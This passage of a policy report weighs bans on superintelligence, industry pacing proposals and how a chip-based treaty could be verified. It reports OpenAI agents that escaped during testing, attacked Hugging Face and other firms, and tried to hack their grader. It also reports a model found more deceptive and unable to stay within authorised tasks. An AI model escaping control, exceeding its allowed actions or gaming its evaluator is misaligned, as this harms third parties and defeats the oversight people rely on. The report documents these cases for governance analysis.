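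Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is functionally the same as the openly nationalist plan to win the race, because both assume that we are the good guys and must therefore get there first. The criticism is fair, since every competitor can believe the same of itself, but it doesn't answer Decker's point about what the others would do in the meantime.

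Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, comes closer to an answer. A company could stop its research into more capable models, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if nobody followed. It would lose some of its lead but would not have to give up the race. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was working, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

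An American ban would stop careless American companies along with careful ones, but it would not stop Chinese companies. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) estimate that rival states can match frontier abilities within months. If so, a ban lasting several years would give up the American lead, unless foreign developers depend so heavily on American advances that they would slow down too. They probably depend on them somewhat, but it would be rash to base a policy on that. This objection is strong against a national ban but much weaker against an international one.

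### The benefits people would lose

The policy analyst Daniel Castro calls AI "knowledge applied through computation" and thinks a government cannot outlaw it any more than it can outlaw mathematics. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* summarises his case. He also points to AI's role in identifying new antibiotics for drug-resistant infections. Instead of a ban, he would rely on audits and incident reports.

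The comparison with mathematics has since become more literal. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In software security, Anthropic responded to its Mythos model's hacking ability with Project Glasswing, which aimed to strengthen defences before attackers had similar tools.

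Supporters can reply that these models already exist, and that a pause on development would leave them in use unless a broad precursor rule also covered them. People would lose whatever the next models would have done, and the value of that varies a great deal. A theorem is still worth having if it is proved ten years late, but a drug can't help patients who died before it was discovered.

Whether a ban would save lives overall depends heavily on how dangerous AI is, as some rough arithmetic shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all those deaths and that a ban delayed it by ten years. Then 600 million people would die during the delay, about 7 percent of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, a ban would have to cut the chance of human extinction by more than 7 percentage points to save more lives than it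 lost. If superintelligence prevented only one death in ten, the figure would drop below 1 point. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider either figure trivial compared with the danger. Decker, who sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years, might doubt that a ban starting today would reduce the risk by even the lower figure.

### The power to enforce it

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the powers needed to enforce a ban would stay limited. Nuclear controls took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though they could target enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hard to replace. AI has no equivalent, in their view, because the main techniques are widely known. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, then online access to closed ones, and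 perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. As people got around each control, officials would ask for another. The next powerful technology would bring the same demands, and a response to one danger would eventually become a permanent power over what people may publish and research.

Their main precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory "backdoors" to let officials read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible. The example shows that governments can misjudge a technology badly, but also that they can back down. The comparison with AI is limited, because nobody thought that a single copy of an encryption program could end civilisation.

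Ban supporters answer that power is already concentrating. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presented the American bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Buterin, who is skeptical of strong states, worries that a small group in one country will decide who becomes a second-class citizen of the new world. Even Ball fears the imbalance if AI companies reach market values of $50 trillion. So a government has to compare the danger of a strong regulator with the danger of companies, or a government allied with them, controlling the most powerful technology. Courts and elections offer some protection against a regulator, but they might offer very little against a company that has superintelligence.

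How intrusive enforcement would be also depends on what inspectors have to look at. Checking a few hundred large data centres is far less intrusive than reading everyone's email, but restricting research into algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, is much closer to what Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

### Resilience instead of prohibition

The most developed alternative began with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, rather than a separate species that might outwit its makers. Companies have to build products around a new AI ability, reorganise their work and deal with regulators before it has much economic effect. Economists call this spread into use diffusion, and it is slow even when the technology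 itself advances quickly.

Slow diffusion gives society time to adjust to changes in employment, but it doesn't protect against criminals, who can use a new tool the day they get it. Kapoor and Narayanan's answer to misuse is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When self-spreading programs began to wreck computers, software makers patched faster and paid outsiders to report flaws, and governments did not ban the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI. They also warn that drastic interventions would "make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

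They have had to defend this view against the events of 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted much of their economics but not their confidence about safety, arguing that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee. They replied in May that automated tools had for years been better than humans at finding software flaws, and that defenders had learned to use them. They conceded that the transition would be rough for schools, hospitals and power grids, and that restricting access to advanced models might help for a while.

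In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. In September he responded to a chart from Anthropic showing how much of the company's work AI now does. He argued that software companies had handed nearly all their coding to AI without the explosion in output people expected, and that humans would remain a bottleneck in AI research too. He thinks this bottleneck is good for safety and worth protecting.

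Ban supporters think the year's events strengthened their case. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, point to the OpenAI agents that escaped onto the internet and by July were hacking other companies. This is a problem for the resilience argument, which is mostly about malicious people using AI. No such person was involved here, and slow diffusion protected nobody. But better defences at the companies the agents attacked would have helped, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect.

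The disagreement is largely about speed. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates AI's direction from how fast and how far it will go, and people who agree on the direction can differ sharply on the speed and extent. Resilience takes years of legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for competence at these tasks. Most of that work will be unfinished if superintelligence is three years away, but if it is thirty years away, a ban now would do harm for decades before it was needed.

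### Impossible or only costly

Lost benefits and concentrated power are possible harms of a ban that works, since a law that everyone ignored would not delay any medicines. Resilience is an argument that a ban is unnecessary, but a government could improve hospital software and also prohibit superintelligence.

The definition argument does hold against a ban that names only the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, because such a ban can't be applied in time. Bans on tested abilities or unsupervised AI research avoid this problem, but they would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. Competition can defeat a ban in a single country, but only if rivals keep developing AI and can catch up.

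Some opponents say both that a ban is unenforceable and that it would create an overbearing state, which seem to conflict. Kapoor and Narayanan reconcile the two claims by arguing that people would keep getting around the controls and governments would keep tightening them, so the public would get the surveillance without the safety. That could happen, and it would be worse than either an effective ban or no ban. But the argument depends on their claim that AI has no physical bottleneck, which Miotti and Scher et al. dispute because frontier training still depends on chips. If training stops needing those chips, a lasting ban is probably impossible, whatever governments agree to.

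## The case for regulating and slowing AI instead of banning it

Many people at the companies building frontier AI reject both a ban and the Trump administration's wish to leave AI as it is. They expect somebody to build very powerful AI whatever any one country decides, so they want governments to control how fast companies develop it and what checks they must pass. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless.

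He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have used the extra time well. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

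### Testing AI as regulators test aircraft

Amodei had asked for less a few months earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. It compared frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if their makers are careless. Until then, Anthropic had campaigned mainly for transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei decided that these laws were no longer enough after the company's Mythos model showed what AI could do in hacking. He proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft.

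Under his proposal, an independent tester would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model's release only if the tests showed an unacceptable risk from one of the four dangers, and there would be protections against political favouritism. This resembles licensing, but it would not limit what companies train.

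Aviation regulators know most of the ways an aircraft can fail because investigators have studied crashes for about a century. AI regulators would have to guess much more. Drawing on Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, Amodei admits that this is hard, because under a rigid list of requirements, minor items can take up 95 percent of the compliance work while some of the biggest risks are left out.

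Unlike an aircraft in a hangar, an AI model may cause harm before it is released. The OpenAI agents that escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, were still in testing (see KQ2), so a check before release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter. More than 1,300 people had signed it by early September, according to Fortune (2026). The letter warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories therefore ask the US government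 to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Amodei signed, as did OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also lists Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The companies were less united. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called tight control of AI "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

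In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz collects several signatories' widely differing explanations. Dean Ball, who opposes a ban on superintelligence, wants a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". This makes sense if one expects progress to accelerate sharply, as the policy analyst Samuel Hammond does. Hammond thinks that once AI research is fully automated, an improvement that now takes three to six months could come at least once a day. Ball could then consider it a slowdown if companies held progress to five times its present speed, though most of the public would find that pace alarming.

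Drake Thomas of Anthropic, another signatory, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 percent, a figure he calls very approximate. He would use the extra time to develop better ways to see inside models, outside audits and much stronger controls. Ball and Thomas could both sign the letter because it calls for the means to slow AI development without specifying when to use them.

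### Three steps

By 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wanted to start slowing AI development, for two reasons. Since roughly the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face attack also worried him despite its small cost, because the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

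His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing, staff-like access, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
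3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

The first step goes further than the June proposal, because evaluators inside a company might notice a problem during training. The second is the slowdown, which Amodei says needs government help because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". The obstacle is probably competition law, since rivals that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Hammond suggests using the Defense Production Act to give the companies a narrow exemption to share safety practices, pay for independent checks and agree on delays.

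Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training, but he does not specify a speed. Others have suggested ways to set one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, mentions capping the compute that companies spend on research while they continue to sell AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed reserving a minimum share of compute for safety work, or requiring a "safety case", a documented argument that a system is safe. A cap on research compute is the easiest to state as a number, but it would not account for progress from better algorithms.

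The other company leaders answered quickly. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). By that night Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

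### How much time a lead can buy

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) explains Amodei's view that American companies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, Amodei argues, Chinese projects would take the risks the Americans were avoiding, and if no disaster followed, China could dominate the democracies militarily.

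Simple arithmetic shows how tight this limit is. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, meaning that the rival would need six months at full speed to reach the leader's present position. If the leader halves its speed and the rival does not, the rival gains half a month every month, and the lead is gone in twelve months. In general:

months until the rival catches up = lead in months ÷ (1 − leader's speed as a fraction of full speed)

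| Lead at the start | Leader stops | Half speed | Three-quarter speed | Nine-tenths speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 120 months |

The leader can't delay by more than its lead without falling behind its rivals, whether it stops or slows down. Twelve months at half speed produces six months of progress, and 24 months at three-quarter speed produces 18. Either way, the leader ends up six months behind its own schedule, the same delay as a six-month stop.

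Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but if the lead is only a matter of months, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, his limit does not allow that much delay without an agreement with China or a longer lead. He is trying for both. The September essay also asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). As Stan's headline suggests, asking for these controls could make it harder to start negotiations.

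This calculation assumes that both sides would move equally fast at full speed. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, and that a leading American lab's advantage might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese lab. At half speed, the American lab would then move at 95 percent of the Chinese lab's pace, and a six-month lead would last ten years instead of one. The 1.9 figure is speculative, though. If American labs were almost twice as fast and nobody copied them, their lead should already be growing quickly.

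Copying may explain why it isn't. A rival can train its model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, or steal the better model's weights. If half of the rival's progress came from imitation and the leader halved its speed, the rival would slow to three-quarters of its speed, and a six-month lead would last 24 months. Theft could end that lead overnight, so Parrack wants some of the time gained to go toward security.

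A careful company might also lose less ground than the table suggests, because accidents cause delays too. A company that loses two months a year to failed training runs and emergency stops is working at about 83 percent of full speed. If a steadier pace prevented those losses, the company could slow to that level and still make the same progress.

Bauschard raises a more basic objection, that nobody has defined the lead. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots, factories and working AI systems, and a slightly better model does not by itself win a war. A very large American lead could be dangerous if Beijing feared that the lead would soon become permanent and acted against Taiwan first. These are good reasons to doubt that a government could calculate how far to slow down, but the constraint remains, because any government that believes it is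 in a race will want some margin.

### Whose interests a slowdown would serve

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not trust the industry to restrain itself. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

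The timing is suspicious, but it is weak evidence of motive. A leading company that slows down will lose its lead unless its competitors slow down too, so a cynical chief executive and a frightened one would both ask for a common limit. It is more useful to ask whom the rules would hurt. Compulsory tests would burden a small company more than Anthropic, although a high compute threshold would exempt most small companies.

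Karpf's better point is that embedded evaluators have no enforcement power when they are there at a company's invitation. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but bankers listen to supervisors because the government can punish the bank. Amodei does want governments to make the arrangement compulsory for other frontier companies, but until they do, it depends on the company's goodwill.

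Other critics ask why the companies need a government to make them stop. Responding to the employees' letter, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Michael Kratsios made the same point for the White House. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, relays Anthropic's answer that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public deliberation that is missing.

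That is a fair answer to a demand for a complete stop, but it does not excuse a company from slowing down a little. The arithmetic for countries also applies to companies. A company three months ahead of its nearest competitor could work at nine-tenths speed for two and a half years before the competitor caught up. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission, so by his own account it can tolerate some delay.

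### Why some think pacing is too weak

Supporters of a stop accept much of Amodei's reasoning but think his conclusion is too mild. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead allows. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

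That fallback is close to what Amodei proposes as the main plan. The two plans differ on whether to pause before negotiating, and on whether researchers need a year or two or many more to align a superintelligence. Nobody has done it, so both estimates are guesses, but Amodei's plan depends more on his guess being right. If researchers need ten years, using up a six-month lead achieves little, and an international agreement becomes essential.

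In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing in general, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over building better AI. The speed limit resembles the British bill's offence of automated AI research. A strict enough version would in effect ban one line of research, so on this point Amodei is closer to supporters of a ban than he sounds.

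### What the companies have done since September

Frontier companies had begun to interrupt their work before the September essay. Fortune reported that by 9 September OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training during investigations. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had decided in August that its Astra model had reached the company's own "critical" danger threshold, and locked it down. Accounts differ on what happened next. Axios reported that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, while Gibson wrote on 14 September that the company had delayed the launch the week before to strengthen safeguards.

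A clearer delay came in late September, when OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and this cancellation have together delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Cancelling a finished product is expensive, and this case shows that a safety test can stop a release. But these delays followed accidents and failed tests rather than a plan to slow down, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

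Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, which the voluntary White House accord also encourages. Amodei describes this and other changes at Anthropic as first steps towards following his proposed law before it exists.

None of this amounts to a measurable slowdown. In the 30 November essay Amodei himself wrote that "now everything is happening faster". Release dates are a poor guide to a company's pace, because it can withhold a model from customers and still use it to develop the next one. Hammond suspects that by early 2027 companies will keep new models private by default. To tell whether a company had slowed down, outsiders would need to know how much compute it used for research and how much of that research its models did unaided. Embedded evaluators could collect those figures, but the public would learn them only if the evaluators were free to publish.

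## Could a limit on AI development be verified?

Embedded evaluators can ask a company to open its records. Rival governments that had agreed to limit AI would need more than access to records, because each would suspect the other of running a project that appears in none. How well they could check would depend on what they had agreed to limit. AI developers need chips, algorithms and data, but anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset and carry it over a border unnoticed, so most proposals start with chips.

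### Why chips are the usual point of control

TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, is one of several bottlenecks in the supply of advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, that only three firms produce the fast memory the chips need and that a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher (2025) guessed in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early version of the draft treaty, that about three factories in the world make the main processors. Nobody could easily build a replacement for this supply chain in secret, although China has begun to make some notable AI chips of its own.

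Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide once they are running. The field measures computing capacity in H100s, Nvidia chips that each draw about as much power as a home. A data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much electricity as a fair-sized town. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the largest known site has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and that a site that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Companies usually announce such sites.

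Chips are still harder to monitor than enriched uranium. The same chips can run an existing model for customers one day and train a new one the next, so inspectors need to know what the chips are being used for as well as where they are.

### The draft agreement, step by step

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is one of the most detailed plans for checking a limit. It would begin with the United States and China, if they were willing, and invite every other country to join. The two governments would form an Executive Council, and a technical body would do the daily work, subject to a veto by either of them. The rules for training a new model depend on how much compute the training uses:

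- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model, apart from special exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must first show the technical body its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10^22, nobody needs permission.

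For further training of models that already exist, the upper limit is 10^23.

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

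Inspectors would have continuous access to the declared facilities and would use tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The draft also provides for "challenge inspections" of suspected secret sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country.

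A serious weakness of challenge inspections is that the Executive Council must approve each one unanimously, so Washington or Beijing could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, gives a country no right to refuse, though Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no state has ever used the procedure. Under the AI draft, each of the two powers would fall back on its own intelligence services, and a veto would itself look suspicious.

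The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. A government accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. If its explanation did not satisfy the other members, they could escalate from trade sanctions and visa bans to sabotaging computers, seizing chips and, as a last resort, bombing data centres. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression.

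Scher and colleagues believe that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, though they call their numerical limits guesses. Besides new methods of development, they worry that small data centres may be too hard to find and that a country might sabotage its own search for chips. Scher also said in a talk that verifying the research ban "looks pretty hard".

### Working the thresholds

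The limits are easier to judge as numbers of chips and days. A modern AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so suppose it achieves 40 percent of that. In a day it performs:

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations

Reaching 10^24 therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, which is 29 days for 1,000 chips or five years for 16. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 16 chips because they assume that the chips run at 50 percent of their peak speed and use less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles that peak. Either wait would put off most people, but two years is not very long for a government.

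Other proposals set the bar much higher. Two of the plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one of them co-written by Andrea Miotti, prohibit training only above 10^27 operations. On the 40 percent assumption, the times are:

| Chips | To reach 10^22 | To reach 10^24 | To reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 8 years |
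| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

The largest known data centre could exceed 10^24 operations in under half an hour. Monthly inspections would be useless at sites of that size, so the draft requires continuous monitoring.

### Finding the chips

Finding undeclared sites is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably pick out data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, mainly because large sites need distinctive cooling equipment. In a test, one researcher's image-recognition program found every site above that size and missed every one below it. A site with 1,000 chips looks much like any other commercial building. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner is actively hiding it, though 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

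Sales records help, but they have gaps. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A thousand chips, about one in every 20,000, would be enough to break the 10^24 limit in a month, and an inventory of a global industry is unlikely to be accurate enough to show that so few are missing.

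One such breach would do little harm at first. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so a cheat who only just broke the limit using 2025 methods would probably end up with a weaker model. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave this margin. A limit of 10^27 operations leaves much less margin but is far easier to police, because a hidden site would need either 100,000 chips or many years to exceed it.

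American controls on selling advanced chips to China show how chips go missing in practice. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. The company is investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, or its affiliates diverted chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia has found no proof so far, but Megaspeed blocked some of its attempts to inspect shipments. The Justice Department is investigating too.

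Smuggling under export controls is imperfect evidence of how a treaty would work. The United States is trying to keep chips out of a country that wants them, and it relies partly on a seller that earns money from every sale. Under the draft agreement, both governments would count chips, and no one could legally own a large cluster outside the system. But inspectors would have to find the existing chips in the first 120 days, including those already smuggled, and the smugglers have experience hiding them.

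### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

To estimate how quickly better algorithms weaken a fixed limit, Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. After three years, it would be 27 times lower. A model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would then take about 3.7 × 10^22, so 16 chips could train it in 67 days instead of five years.

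Threefold is probably too slow. The best current estimate comes from Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. Ho puts the gain at around tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The range makes an enormous difference to a treaty:

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after three years | Time on 16 chips |
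|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end, Epoch AI) | 1/8 | 7 months |
| 3× (Scher and colleagues) | 1/27 | 67 days |
| 10× (best estimate, Epoch AI) | 1/1,000 | 2 days |
| 50× (high end, Epoch AI) | 1/125,000 | 21 minutes |

If training efficiency rose tenfold a year, then after two years a run of 10^22 operations, which needs no permission, would produce what a prohibited run produces today. Efficiency gains would also weaken a higher limit. Suppose a dangerous model would now take 10^27 operations, or 79 years on 1,000 hidden chips. After three years of gains, the same chips could train it in three years if efficiency rose threefold annually, or in 29 days if it rose tenfold.

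All these estimates are based on little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of twofold to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found individual cases from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and described its own method as "quite unreliable". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, gives a figure of about sixtyfold. Ho's own guess might change from day to day, as Ho admits.

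Progress would also be slower under a treaty, because all these rates come from a period when researchers could work freely and the compute behind leading models grew about fivefold a year. Some of the gains seem to depend on that growth. An earlier estimate put ten years of improvements at a factor of 22,000, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates that the same improvements might be worth only a factor of 20 at very small scales, or about 1.35-fold a year. If so, someone with a small hidden cluster would benefit much less than the headline rates suggest. However, these scales are far smaller than any run the draft would regulate, and Ho warns that the paper's larger figures are extrapolated far beyond its experiments.

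Ho suspects that most of the progress comes from better training data, some of it written by other models. That kind of progress would be hard to stop with a treaty, because distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, takes so little compute. In an early example, a smaller version of a language model called BERT kept 97 percent of the original's ability with 3 percent of the compute. A hidden project could train on the outputs of any capable model on the internet.

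Governments could respond by lowering the limits, and the draft lets the technical body do so at once in an emergency. But with each reduction, inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case, and this is their main reason for wanting to restrict research.

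### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors inside a declared data centre have an easier task, though their tools are unfinished. They mostly need to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, which is called inference. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange far more data than inference did, so slower cables between groups of chips would hamper training and leave inference largely unaffected. This would stop working once somebody learned to train well over slow connections, so the draft would also restrict research on that.

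Alternatively, the owner could declare every job the chips had done, and inspectors could rerun a sample elsewhere to see if the results matched. The chips themselves could log what they were running, but a government that owns the chips could tamper with them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, without relying on any processor that both sides would have to trust. These records would only be raw evidence, and inspectors would still need other techniques to establish whether a job was legal.

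If all of this failed, inspectors could have a site's power shut off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable, so a declared site can always be made to comply if the parties will accept the disruption. That disruption would be large, since the same chips run the AI services people use every day.

Inspections cannot control models that are already public. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each, and had released the weights of many of them. The draft lets people keep using these models but limits further training to 10^23 operations. On the earlier assumptions, 16 undeclared chips would take six months to reach that limit. An agreement could therefore slow the improvement of public models, but those models get better every year that governments delay.

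### Checking research

Restrictions on research are harder to verify than restrictions on chips, because an idea takes up no space. Scher catalogues 28 measures that might help, in the 2026 paper on the subject:

- Eight are for finding secret projects. They include whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, international search warrants, sting operations and lie detectors, although scientists have not shown that lie detectors are reliable.
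- Twelve apply to organisations known to have the relevant skills, such as today's AI companies. Examples are AI that reads all their code, resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, and advance registration of research plans.
- Five check the use of declared chips, for instance by looking for unfamiliar methods in training code or allowing only approved models to run.
- Three try to keep dangerous knowledge, and AI models able to do AI research, from being developed or spreading.

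Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, both well established, to work best against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI might also need to offer asylum, since the informant could be reporting on a government. For known companies, Scher prefers to have AI review code and what people ask models to do, which could alert a human inspector only when something looked wrong. These reviews need much more development, and inspectors would have to be sure that the reviewing AI had seen everything and that nobody had tricked it.

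Another promising measure is to inspect the training code on large declared clusters for new methods. A secret team might invent a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would need many more chips to get the full benefit. If it tried to use those in a monitored data centre, inspectors would notice the unfamiliar method.

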